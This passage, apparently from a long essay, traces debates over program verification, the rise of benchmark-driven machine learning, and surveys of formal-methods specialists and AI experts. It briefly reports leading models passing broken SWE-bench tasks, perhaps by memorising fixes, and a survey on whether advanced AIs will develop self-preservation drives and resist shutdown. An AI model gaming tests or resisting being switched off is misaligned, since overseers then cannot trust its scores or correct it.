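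In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport explained that people had misunderstood his aim, which was to change the association's policy on publishing algorithms. The policy, set out in the same issue as the 1979 paper, had rules about the form of the code and even the comments, but it did not require authors to give any argument that their algorithm worked. Lamport thought the critics had made some excellent observations but had framed the debate as one between the most naive supporters of verification and sensible engineers who ignored it. He conceded that there were "quite a few" of these naive supporters.

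Most of the other correspondents were delighted with the paper. Richard Hill, who had spent ten years on statistical software, couldn't recall any case where a proof would have been useful. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent 48% of their staff hours on maintaining and enhancing programs. Only 17% of that time (about 8% of all hours) went on emergency fixes and routine debugging, while 40% went on improvements that users had asked for. Hill concluded that programmers needed far more help writing the right specification than proving that they had met it.

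Academics as well as practitioners criticized program verification. *The Proof of Correctness Wars*, a later column in the same magazine, points out that the first attack came from inside the universities. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were academic theorists at Georgia Tech and Yale who could easily follow a formal proof. The sides don't divide neatly by age either, since Perlis was a generation older than his co-authors. Of the nine letters printed before Lamport's, three came from universities, and one of those, from Harvey Abramson at the University of British Columbia, was among the most scornful of verification.

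### After the first verified programs

The 1979 paper predicted, wrongly, that the message "VERIFIED" would never appear for a real program of any size. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) cites correctness proofs for sophisticated hardware, an optimising compiler and parts of modern operating systems. In 2025, Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, also answered the 1979 critique by pointing to verified programs.

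People still don't read these proofs. In a 1979 reply that Asperti and colleagues quote, W. D. Maurer explained why that might not matter. Nobody reads the machine code that a compiler produces, because programmers trust the compiler, and they could come to trust a verifier in the same way. People can then direct the reading and criticism that De Millo and colleagues valued at the specification and at the proof checker, which thousands of proofs share.

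Mathematicians have also found limits to checking proofs by reading them. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, using extensive computation. After three years the referees believed the proof but could not check it thoroughly, so Hales started a project to have a computer check it. Asperti and colleagues distinguish two purposes of a proof, certifying that a statement is true and explaining why, and would leave the certifying to computers.

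In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) admitted to a "mixed feeling" about the old paper. He mainly defended the idea that a great proof gives insight and helps people prove other things. Mathematicians can also complain that the Lean proofs AI systems now write don't do this. The argument has less force for safety, because passengers don't need the proof of a brake controller to give insight as long as it is correct.

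Lipton also asked, "Who proves that the specification is correct?", a question still unanswered after forty years of program verification. Maurer largely conceded the objection when he replied that a correctness proof has a formal step and an informal one, and that neither is valid without the other. Michael Jackson, whose work on specification Hill had recommended in 1979, later responded to a proposal for large-scale verification by calling the formalisation of the world outside the computer "inevitably imperfect".

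Groce, a software engineering researcher, thinks the 1979 paper probably also contributed to a "proof winter" in research funding, though he gives no figures. He also notes that De Millo helped to inspire mutation testing, in which engineers plant small faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them. So at least one of the critics had his own alternative to develop.

### Fetzer's argument about physical machines

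James Fetzer, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota in Duluth, thought that De Millo and colleagues had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. In "Program Verification: The Very Idea", which *Communications of the ACM* published in September 1988, he argued that the obstacle was logical. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, set out the dispute for mathematicians a year later. Fetzer's reasoning went roughly as follows:

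1. A proof derives its conclusion from axioms, so it gives certainty only about the abstract objects that the axioms describe.
2. An algorithm is an abstract object, and a proof can establish what it does.
3. A program running on a computer is a physical process, and people learn how physical things behave from experience, which is never certain.
4. No proof can therefore guarantee what a running program will do, and people who believe otherwise may rely on it too much.

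Ten researchers replied to Fetzer's article in March 1989, in a letter headed *Editorial Process Verification*. They wrote that verification did not aim at an absolute guarantee about physical hardware, that Fetzer had cited almost none of its literature, and that he seemed unaware of work on compilers, operating systems and hardware. They called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and blamed the editors for printing it. Fetzer answered that compilers and operating systems are physical things too, and compared the ten to religious zealots.

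Peter Denning, the editor in chief, then described how the magazine had handled the manuscript. Because Fetzer presented it as philosophy, it went to the editor for social aspects, who took it through four rounds of revision with four computer scientists as reviewers. It could have gone instead to John Rushby, a verification researcher who edited the section on dependable computing and knew more about proof than the other section editors.

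Fetzer may have attacked a position that nobody held. His main target was Tony Hoare, who in 1969 had published a set of rules for proving programs correct. Hoare wrote that people could in principle deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. But he had added "in any given environment", as the mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out in a 1990 letter to Barwise's column. Barwise had left those words out of his quotation, and Fetzer had discussed the passage without noticing the omission. Fetzer also quoted Hoare's 1986 description of computers as "mathematical machines", but left out his subsequent remark that "all the actual evidence is against" such principles.

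Others were less guarded than Hoare. John McCarthy, in *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985), called it "a mathematical disgrace" that people debug programs, and wanted them to replace debugging with computer-checked proofs. Fetzer misread Hoare, but his warning did apply to some advocates of program proof.

Most of his argument still holds. Verification engineers now accept the first three steps whenever they list hardware as part of the trusted base. The fourth step is right about guarantees, but it gives no reason to avoid proofs. Bevier, Smith and Young, three of the calmer critics, observed that a physical logic gate usually behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters, and that refusing to connect the two would rule out physical science as well. Barwise agreed. All applied mathematics concerns models, and people have better evidence for their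 models of processors than for most others.

Fetzer later insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. His ten critics said much the same when they denied seeking absolute guarantees, so the two sides differed mainly in their use of the word "verification" and in their tone. In *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) quickly refutes the claim that verification is impossible. If a specification is so weak that every program meets it, a one-step proof shows that a real program on real hardware meets it too. The argument is correct, but such a proof has no practical value.

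Barwise thought the serious difficulty was modelling what lies outside the computer. A proof about a whole system needs a model of its surroundings and its users, including their beliefs, their desires and their skill with a mouse. He wrote that modelling a computer is "a piece of cake" by comparison. Engineers have the same problem when they want a specification for a pedestrian detector or a chatbot.

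### The VIPER microprocessor

The next dispute was about a commercial claim made for VIPER, a microprocessor that researchers at the UK Ministry of Defence had designed for safety-critical uses. *The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie, 1991) describes it as the first commercially available microprocessor for which anyone claimed a proof that the design was correct.

The designers had described VIPER at several levels. The top level stated what each instruction should do, the next broke this into the main steps, the third divided the chip into functional blocks, and the lowest gave the individual logic gates. A complete proof would have to show that each description agrees with the one above it. Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge used a proof checker to work on the upper links. She called her 1987 report on the first link *A Proof of Correctness*. She proved only part of the link to the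 blocks, and her 1988 report on it had the more modest title *Correctness Properties*. For the step down to the gates, the Ministry's researchers relied partly on simulation.

Cohn cautioned in 1989 that a proof can only relate one description of a chip to another description, and cannot cover the physical chip or the designers' intentions. Fetzer praised her paper, though he was surprised that she was one of three Cambridge researchers who rejected his own argument.

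Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, of the American company Computational Logic, reviewed VIPER in a 1990 report with "Partial Verification" in its title. They judged that the design had been extensively simulated and informally checked, but not all of it had been formally verified. Donald Good, one of the ten who attacked Fetzer, worked at the same company. So VIPER's critics included specialists in proof, who objected because they defined "proof" more strictly than the people selling the chip did.

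Charter Technologies, a small British company that sold development tools for VIPER, sued the Ministry over the claim. It withdrew the suit in 1991, so no judge ruled on what the Ministry had promised by saying "proof". MacKenzie (2003), in *Computers and the Sociology of Mathematical Proof*, refers to the suit as the first litigation centred on the meaning of that word. A ruling would have been difficult, because two experts could agree on every line that Cohn had proved and still disagree about whether the design as a whole counted as proved.

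In April 1991 the Ministry issued Interim Defence Standard 00-55, which required formal methods for safety-critical software in defence equipment. The standard distinguished formal proof from the kind of rigorous argument that mathematicians publish. Suppliers now had to use the customer's definitions, whatever they had learned at university. *The Proof of Correctness Wars* reports that practitioners used formal methods grudgingly when they had to and otherwise ignored them. If that is accurate, contracts made engineers use formal methods without changing their beliefs.

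### MacKenzie's interviews and documents

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, covered these episodes in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001). According to the review in American Scientist (2002), he, his students and his colleagues carried out dozens of interviews and combined them with the technical literature. They spoke to Dijkstra, Hoare and De Millo, among many others. Interviews can reveal reasons that people omit from an angry letter, but the interviewees were recalling arguments from decades earlier, and most of them were eminent.

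MacKenzie found the same two ideals of proof that the defence standard separated. One is a formal derivation that a machine can check, and the other is an argument that convinces competent people. He also found several "cultures of proving" among people who use computers for proofs. Some accept only steps that have passed through a small, well-understood checker, while others also accept results from larger and faster programs. In one case, national security priorities influenced how researchers built a theorem prover. Specialists with similar training could therefore work to different standards, depending partly on who funded their work.

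All of these groups had to trust somebody's judgement, because at some point a person has to decide that the checking has gone far enough. An early computer-aided proof of the four-colour theorem collapsed when a second run of the program gave a different result, perhaps because of a hardware fault or a different version of the software. The developers of the ACL2 prover were using it to verify its own code, but a faulty prover might wrongly pass that code.

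These histories show that training alone doesn't determine what evidence people demand. If it did, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis would have sided with Dijkstra, and the experts in proof would have defended VIPER. Nancy Leveson, who had run the experiment with John Knight on shared failures, signed the letter defending verification. But the histories don't show how common such exceptions were, because people who write to magazines tend to have strong opinions and historians are drawn to loud disputes. An engineer who quietly approved a product on its test results in 1985 left no record for MacKenzie to find. The cases also don't separate the effects of training from those of age or job.

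### Reliable software without proof

By the 1990s people relied on a great deal of software that nobody had proved correct, and it mostly worked. Hoare's 1996 paper *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* attributed this to ordinary engineering. Companies reviewed designs carefully and ran many targeted tests, and programmers removed errors found in products already in use. They also over-engineered their programs, adding checks for conditions that should never arise, a kind of protection that Euclid's designers had thought unnecessary. Proof had played only a small direct part, though Hoare credited research on it with some of the ideas behind good practice.

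Asperti and colleagues argue that long formal proofs must be manageable because programs are. A program is also a long text in a strict formal language, and people write millions of lines that mostly run without crashing.

Cook (2018), in *Software quality*, finds it interesting that Hoare wrote such a paper, because he also invented quicksort, a sorting method that performs terribly in the worst case but very well on average. Cook writes that most bugs do little harm, and he doubts that spending another billion dollars on verification would be a realistic way to save a $300 million space probe.

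This reasoning works only if people can survive the failures and learn from them. Programmers can repair a word processor after its users complain, but whoever approves an airliner has to decide before there is any such experience to learn from.

Hoare continued to pursue proof, and in 2003 he proposed a grand challenge for computer science, to build a compiler that would verify the programs it translated.

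## Historical studies of how test scores became machine learning's standard

While computer scientists argued about proving programs correct, the people who paid for speech recognition couldn't tell whether the research was working. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, wrote in 1969 that speech recognition attracted money much as schemes for turning water into gasoline did. He thought nobody learned anything definite from the researchers' impressive demonstrations. Apart from one programme in the early 1970s, American funders largely avoided the subject until the mid-1980s.

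### The speech contests

DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, had been funding AI on trust. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, report that its programme managers often couldn't assess the work they paid for, and that researchers avoided embarrassing one another in front of them. One manager resorted to watching the speakers for nervousness and perspiration. Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered this funding as "patient money", and one said the performance metric in those days was "Oh my God it does that?"

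In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed a contest. The agency would define a task, such as transcribing speech, and give every team the same recordings for training. The teams would then run their systems on recordings none of them had heard, and the most accurate system would win the grant. All the teams had to explain their methods to one another. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018) adds that NIST, the US standards institute, did the scoring as a neutral body, and that the organisers wanted protection against what Pierce had called "glamour and deceit".

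Speech researchers usually score a transcript by its word error rate:

(S + D + I) / N

Here N is the number of words the speaker said, and S, D and I are the numbers of words the system substituted, deleted and inserted. If a speaker says "the valve is not open" and the system drops "the", the error rate is 1/5, or 20%. Dropping "not" instead gives the same rate, even though it reverses the meaning. Everyone involved knew the measure was crude in this way, but teams that disagreed on other matters could still agree on the count.

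Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, ran the first contest in 1987 with two entries. A team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a system based on hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which represents speech as a chain of unobserved states and estimates from recordings how likely each state is to produce each sound. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN's model won narrowly, and when Wayne invited five more teams the next year, the statistical approach won easily.

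This history matters for the question of training because DARPA changed what it would pay for while the linguists still held their old views about what counts as evidence. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, believe no other sort of programme could have got American funding at the time. One researcher complained that the contests were like being back in first grade, but people took part because money was scarce.

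The method probably also spread because the field grew. The language researchers recalled conferences at which everybody knew everybody, and some of them saw benchmarks as a way to keep track of progress once the field was too big for that. They were recalling events from 20 or more years earlier, but their accounts fit the abstract of a talk at a 2011 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The abstract describes the contests as a safeguard against fraud that turned out to be a very good way for researchers to communicate.

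Funders and statisticians wanted better evidence, and so did some AI researchers. John McCarthy, who wanted proofs to replace debugging, called for more rigorous evaluation in his 1984 presidential address to the AI researchers' association.

### Theorems about learning

Machine learning also had proofs of its own. In 1984 Leslie Valiant, a theorist of computation, introduced "probably approximately correct" learning, a framework for proving that a learning method will probably end up with a small error. The simplest version extends the calculation for n clean trials. Suppose a program picks from K possible rules and finds one that makes no mistakes on m examples. A bad rule, with a true error rate above ε, would pass all m examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). Since there are at most K bad rules, the chance that any of them passes is less than K × e^(−εm).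 To keep that chance below δ, the program needs

m ≥ (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With a million possible rules, an error limit of 1% and δ = 5%, about 1,700 examples are enough. Like a held-out test, the theorem does not protect against distribution shift, but it lets a researcher prove something about a learned system without defining a pedestrian.

Researchers took theorems like this seriously for two decades. Koch and Peterson attribute the popularity of support vector machines, which took over much of the field in the mid-1990s, partly to the method's statistical guarantees. The first editor of the field's main early journal asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as experiments. Many papers also plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which favored methods that learned from little data.

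### Breiman's two cultures

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman published an article on two cultures in his own discipline. Imagine a hospital that wants to know which patients will have to come back. A statistician from the first culture assumes a form for the process that produces readmissions, perhaps

log-odds of readmission = a + b × age + c × number of earlier stays

and estimates a, b and c from the records. The value of b then tells doctors how much each year of age adds to the risk, provided that the assumed form is about right. A statistician from the second culture treats the process as unknown and accepts any calculation, however opaque, that predicts well for patients whose records played no part in fitting it.

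Breiman thought nearly all statisticians belonged to the first culture, but he sided with the second. He began as an academic probabilist, proving theorems, and then spent 13 years consulting for clients who wanted answers. He said the consulting changed his mind. He is only one person, but his work seems to have influenced his view more than his training did.

Neither of Breiman's two statistical cultures practises formal verification, and a statistician who can interpret the coefficient b hasn't proved anything about how software behaves. The cultures differ on whether a person must understand a process before trusting a statement about it. Verification engineers would mostly say that understanding is necessary, which puts them nearer to the first culture, data modelling.

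Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, tried to track the spread of the second culture through the rest of science. They searched titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, a database of publications, for 255 techniques and found 4.9 million works from 1990 to 2025. They labelled each technique by its aim, so linear regression and logistic regression, the hospital's first method, counted as inference, and neural networks counted as prediction. Since about 2015, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, has grown faster than the overall literature in the physical, life, health and social sciences. Linear and logistic regression have grown at about the same rate as the literature or more slowly.

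That is good evidence that researchers' tools changed, but weaker evidence that their standards did. Logistic regression is still the most common technique over the whole period, appearing in 11% of the works, compared with 4% for deep learning. The use of regression held steady in economics, business and the social sciences between the periods before and after 2015. Researchers can also use logistic regression purely to predict, and abstracts may not mention routine methods. Nor would a keyword count show whether a doctor who reads scans with a neural network still insists on a clinical trial before using it on patients.

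### ImageNet and the end of the competition

Sharing data became easy in the late 1980s, and David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, describes how ranking methods by their scores on a fixed test portion of a dataset became central to machine learning. Researchers in the field published the test portion, which statisticians would have withheld because people who repeatedly tune their systems against it can end up fitting its quirks. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they worked even though they shouldn't have.

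Their biggest success came in 2012 in the ImageNet contest, in which systems label photographs. The contest counted an answer as wrong if the right label wasn't among the system's five best guesses. A neural network called AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, while the runner-up's was 26.2%. AlexNet's design was close to that of a network Yann LeCun had built in 1989, but it ran on graphics cards and had 60 million parameters, compared with about 10,000 in the older network.

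Valiant's theorem illustrates how little the theory of the 1980s could guarantee about AlexNet. If each parameter is a 32-bit number, AlexNet could be any of 2^1,920,000,000 different rules. By the formula above, guaranteeing an error of at most 10% would require some 13 billion photographs, about 10,000 times as many as ImageNet had. Theorists have tighter bounds than this one, but a researcher who insisted on a useful guarantee would still have had to reject the best system in the contest.

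Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking prepared the field for the rise of neural networks. They held 45 long interviews with researchers, officials and executives, read archives such as the papers of the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum, and counted keywords for five approaches in 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. Work on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while work on the other approaches stayed roughly flat. They reason that when a field rewards accuracy above all else, researchers will choose whichever method turns more data and computing power into accuracy, even if nobody can explain the result. A researcher's safest career move is then to improve slightly on the leading method, and the outcome is what they call a monoculture.

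The interviews support the claim about careers. A scientist at Apple called adding data and computation "the path of least resistance", because some improvement is guaranteed. The paper counts can't show that benchmarks caused the shift, since neural networks might have won under any system of judging that considered results. The other methods lost their share of a fast-growing field, but researchers kept publishing on them.

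The sociologists Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières had covered much of this ground in 2018, in the French journal *Réseaux*. They used citation data from scientific publications to follow two rival camps from the 1950s onwards. Symbolic researchers wrote the rules of reasoning into their programs, and connectionists built networks that picked up regularities from data. The symbolic camp sidelined the connectionists for decades, until large datasets and fast processors brought them back. Cardon and colleagues put more weight on where a system's knowledge comes from than on how the field scores its systems. The change in where knowledge comes from may matter more to anyone who wants proofs, because an engineer can check a hand-written rule against a specification but can't check 60 million fitted numbers the same way.

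Benchmark scores have since come to be used in place of other evidence. In *Dead Zone of Accountability*, Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) observe that papers in the applied tracks of the big conferences still tend to rely on standard datasets alone, even when they claim a social benefit. They add that papers at a smaller conference on deployed applications usually offer more varied evidence.

### Alchemy and the steam engine

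In December 2017 the leading machine-learning conference, now called NeurIPS, gave Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht its test-of-time award for a 2007 paper that made support vector machines and similar methods faster to train. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi recalled the "rigor police", colleagues who at the time of the paper would have challenged any claim that lacked a proper analysis. He then said that machine learning had become alchemy.

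Rahimi meant the comparison to alchemy partly as praise, because alchemists gave the world metallurgy and glass-making. But they also believed they could turn lead into gold. Researchers were training networks with tricks that worked for reasons nobody had established, and when a network failed to train, they often couldn't find out why. Rahimi thought this was fine for sharing photographs but not for health care or systems that shape public debate. He asked for simple experiments and theorems that would explain the tricks one at a time.

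LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, answered online within days. He wrote that engineering has usually come before theory, as when people built telescopes before they had a theory of optics and steam engines before thermodynamics. He compared researchers who keep to methods they can analyse to someone who looks for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there. He blamed the same attitude for machine-learning researchers' neglect of neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks worked.

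*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) confirms that before 2012 many researchers thought deep networks lacked theoretical elegance. It reports that they also considered the networks impractical to compute, which was a reasonable objection at the time. Koch and Peterson interpret LeCun as questioning the use of theory altogether. That reading goes too far, because he objected to ignoring methods that researchers "don't (yet) understand" and elsewhere in the reply called understanding a good thing.

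LeCun and Rahimi were mostly answering different questions, so an engineer could agree with both. LeCun's examples are a good reason to let researchers explore methods they can't explain. Rahimi was worried about what other people would come to depend on, such as systems used in hospitals. On that question, the steam engine is an awkward example for LeCun, because boilers kept exploding for much of the nineteenth century.

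Both men had made their careers in machine learning. LeCun, the older of the two, had been training networks since the 1980s, and he defended results without theory. Rahimi wanted the sort of explanation that a physicist would expect, but he did not ask for formal verification. The dispute is therefore also a counterexample to the idea that old-school engineers ask for proof and young ones trust tests.

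People inside the field have kept making his complaint. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, ended a 2020 paper by attributing the success of some network designs to "divine benevolence". In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen, of Google DeepMind, asks why deep learning gets called alchemy when medicine also relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. He answers that a doctor can usually place a question at some level, such as the cell or the organ, but with a network it is often unclear whether single units, the training data or the training process causes a behaviour. He argues that careful testing builds on prior understanding in most engineering but substitutes for it in AI.

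### Benchmarks that wore out

If tests have to replace understanding, their quality matters a great deal. SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard measure of how well AI systems write software. It has 500 problems from the histories of 12 open-source projects. For each problem, the system reads a bug report and changes the code, and the change passes if it satisfies a set of tests hidden from the system. Those tests are in effect a small written specification, so they too can have a specification gap.

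OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for repairs to faults that the description had left out. The flawed problems, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the whole benchmark, so a flawless programmer who could not guess the missing requirements might not have scored much above the best published result of 80.9%.

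OpenAI found that every leading model it examined, including Anthropic's and Google's, could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for at least some tasks, so this material must have been in their training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning referred to a feature from a later version of the software. OpenAI had created this version of the benchmark itself in 2024, with three experts reviewing each candidate problem, so carelessness doesn't explain the problems well. It stopped reporting the scores and recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro.

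The replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, lasted less than half a year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 the company reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, by an independent auditor, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. If OpenAI's figure is right, a system that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70%. The leading system must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, whether by memory, by luck or because the tests were too lenient.

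Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half no longer distinguished the best systems from one another. Older benchmarks were more likely to have stopped doing so. Benchmarks compiled by experts lasted longer, but keeping the test data private made no clear difference. Keeping it private may still be worthwhile, since a benchmark can continue to distinguish systems while measuring the wrong thing.

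No single successor has taken over. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that OpenAI didn't name one this time and asked for new tests written by experienced developers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis switched to DeepSWE, which *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes as 113 expert-checked problems drawn largely from private code. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task would take a person and finds the length at which a system starts to fail. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

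OpenAI also uses GDPval, a set of tasks that professionals write in private. Trained reviewers grade each answer as a whole, which is slow and expensive. This method brings back the expert judgement that DARPA's contests had replaced with a count of wrong words.

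## Surveys of the professions, and whether age explains the difference

Since machine learning is relying on expert judgement again, it would help to know what the experts consider good evidence. Researchers have surveyed verification specialists, engineers who use formal methods at work, and AI experts. They didn't ask any of the three groups the most useful question, which is what each person would need to see before calling a learned system safe. The answers still give some idea of how far apart the professions are.

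### Specialists in proof

*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, by Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, asked 170 leading specialists 30 questions about formal methods, the mathematical techniques that include formal verification. In June 2020, 130 of them answered, including three winners of computing's Turing Award.

In this group, 38% said it was definitely or probably possible to design trustworthy systems without formal methods, and 42% said the same about assessing the quality of complex systems. If training in proof makes people insist on it, the effect ought to show in these answers. Fifteen comments gave counterexamples such as aircraft, and another 16 pointed to alternatives such as testing, simulation and redundancy. Respondents considered some systems reliable without any formal assessment, including Linux and Isabelle/HOL, which is itself a tool for checking proofs.

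Some of the disagreement was about words. Garavel and colleagues noticed that people who answered "probably" with simple systems in mind held the same opinion as people who answered "probably not" with complex ones in mind.

The specialists also saw a lot of value in tests. When asked to pick up to eight areas of a project where formal methods were likely to be most useful, 78% picked generating test cases, the most popular answer, while only 45% picked certifying that the final code is correct.

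The respondents weren't neutral about their own subject. Asked whether formal methods improve safety, 92% said "definitely" and the rest said "probably". Some objected that the questionnaire didn't define "trustworthy" or "quality". Garavel and colleagues attribute these complaints to a culture of mathematical rigour, and suspect that the vague wording made a few experts lose interest. The respondents who complained wanted terms defined before they answered a question, much as they would want a specification before judging a program. Although the survey wasn't designed to elicit these complaints, they may be its best evidence of a distinct epistemic culture.

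One question did ask whether alternatives such as AI or quantum computing would eventually replace formal methods, and 93% said no. That figure isn't very informative, because few specialists in any field would predict their own replacement. One respondent wrote that AI "is wrong in 10 to 25% of the cases". In more than half of the 72 comments, respondents said that AI and formal methods could strengthen each other, for example if formal methods helped to certify learned components and AI guided the search for proofs.

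Garavel and colleagues chose respondents for their prominence and promised them anonymity. They collected no information about age, employer or background, and they did not link one person's answers across questions. As a result, nobody can tell whether the 38% who could do without formal methods were younger than the others, or more likely to work in industry.

### Engineers who use formal methods

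For *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018) surveyed a less eminent group. They advertised an online questionnaire on mailing lists and in LinkedIn groups for safety and software engineers, and collected 216 responses between August 2017 and March 2019. Half of the respondents had used formal methods in practice, as engineers or consultants.

Respondents who had more experience with a technique were more likely to plan to use it again, and most of those who had never tried it had no plans to start. Training may have shaped these preferences, but the survey may also have missed engineers who tried a technique and disliked it, since they have presumably stopped using it and probably don't answer questionnaires about it. Experience also made people more critical, in that respondents with more than three years of it were more likely than beginners to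 call the obstacles tough, especially the difficulty of applying formal methods to large systems.

In Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey, private interest was the strongest reason for using formal methods, and pressure from regulators was a minor one. *The Proof of Correctness Wars* reported the opposite, that practitioners used them grudgingly and only when they had to. The two findings could both be true, because grudging users are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a voluntary survey about formal methods. Gleirscher and Marmsoler estimate that their advertisements reached up to 20,000 people, of whom 1 to 2% responded.

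Gleirscher and Marmsoler's questionnaire recorded years of experience with formal methods, including years of study, but not age. A 50-year-old who took up model checking last year would count as a beginner alongside a 22-year-old student. The groups are therefore closer to professional generations than to age groups. The survey did not cover how either group would judge a learned system.

Surveys within the profession have mostly examined why more people don't use its methods. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), a qualitative survey in industry and academia, does the same, and makes recommendations about usability, automation and how well verification fits into existing workflows. An engineer who skips a proof because the tool is hard to use may have the same standard of evidence as one who writes the proof.

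### AI experts and catastrophic risk

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI on a scale from 1 to 5.

Field found two clusters of beliefs. In the first, which Field calls the "controllable tool" perspective, people who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. In the second, the "uncontrollable agent" perspective, people tended to agree that advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

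These are sets of answers that tend to go together, and they don't divide the respondents into two camps. According to the abstract, 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the results section gives 77%). Yet 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements.

| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
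|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The safety researchers stand out, but there seem to have been only seven of them, since every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh. Most of them had also come through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. The comparison between academics and industry staff is slightly more reliable, because the smaller group had 14 people. The two groups differed by less than half a point on all nine statements.

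Field attributes the lack of concern to many experts' unfamiliarity with the safety literature. In the survey, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Those who knew it less well were more inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in the answers (the correlation squared). With around a hundred respondents, the true correlation could be anything from about −0.4 to almost zero.

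Even a much stronger correlation wouldn't show that training had changed anyone's mind. People who already fear AI are more likely to read the papers that use these terms, and so to learn them, than people who find the fear silly. A fellowship in AI safety presumably attracts people who already have that fear.

Knowing a term is also a poor measure of training. Of these experts, 43% had at most heard of "empirical risk minimisation", the textbook name for how developers train nearly every learned system, though most of them must have done it many times. Similarly, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs, but far fewer knew the technical name for the idea.

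The survey included a randomized experiment. Field assigned each respondent one of four short texts, three warning about technology and one news article that avoided existential risk, and then had them rate the statements again. Opinions barely changed, and the data didn't show that any text had made a difference. This is slight evidence against the theory that ignorance explains the lack of concern. The evidence is weak because only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, which is too few to detect a moderate effect, and because less than five minutes of reading is not comparable to training.

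None of the nine statements mentions evidence, which is the biggest limitation for the question of proof and testing. Someone who firmly believes AI is a controllable tool might still want a proof that the off switch works, while a pessimist who sees it as an "uncontrollable agent" might think proofs about such systems are hopeless and put all their effort into tests. Field also summarises the much larger AI Impacts survey of conference authors, in which roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, but we can't learn from those estimates which evidence would lower them.

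### What each field publishes

Published papers can be used to check questionnaire results, because they show what people chose to work on. Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, examined 140 papers from 2015 to 2020, most of which they found by searching titles for words such as "safety" or "risk". They sorted the papers into those that used machine learning to build a safety-critical system, those that studied the safety of systems with learned parts, and those that used machine learning to analyse safety.

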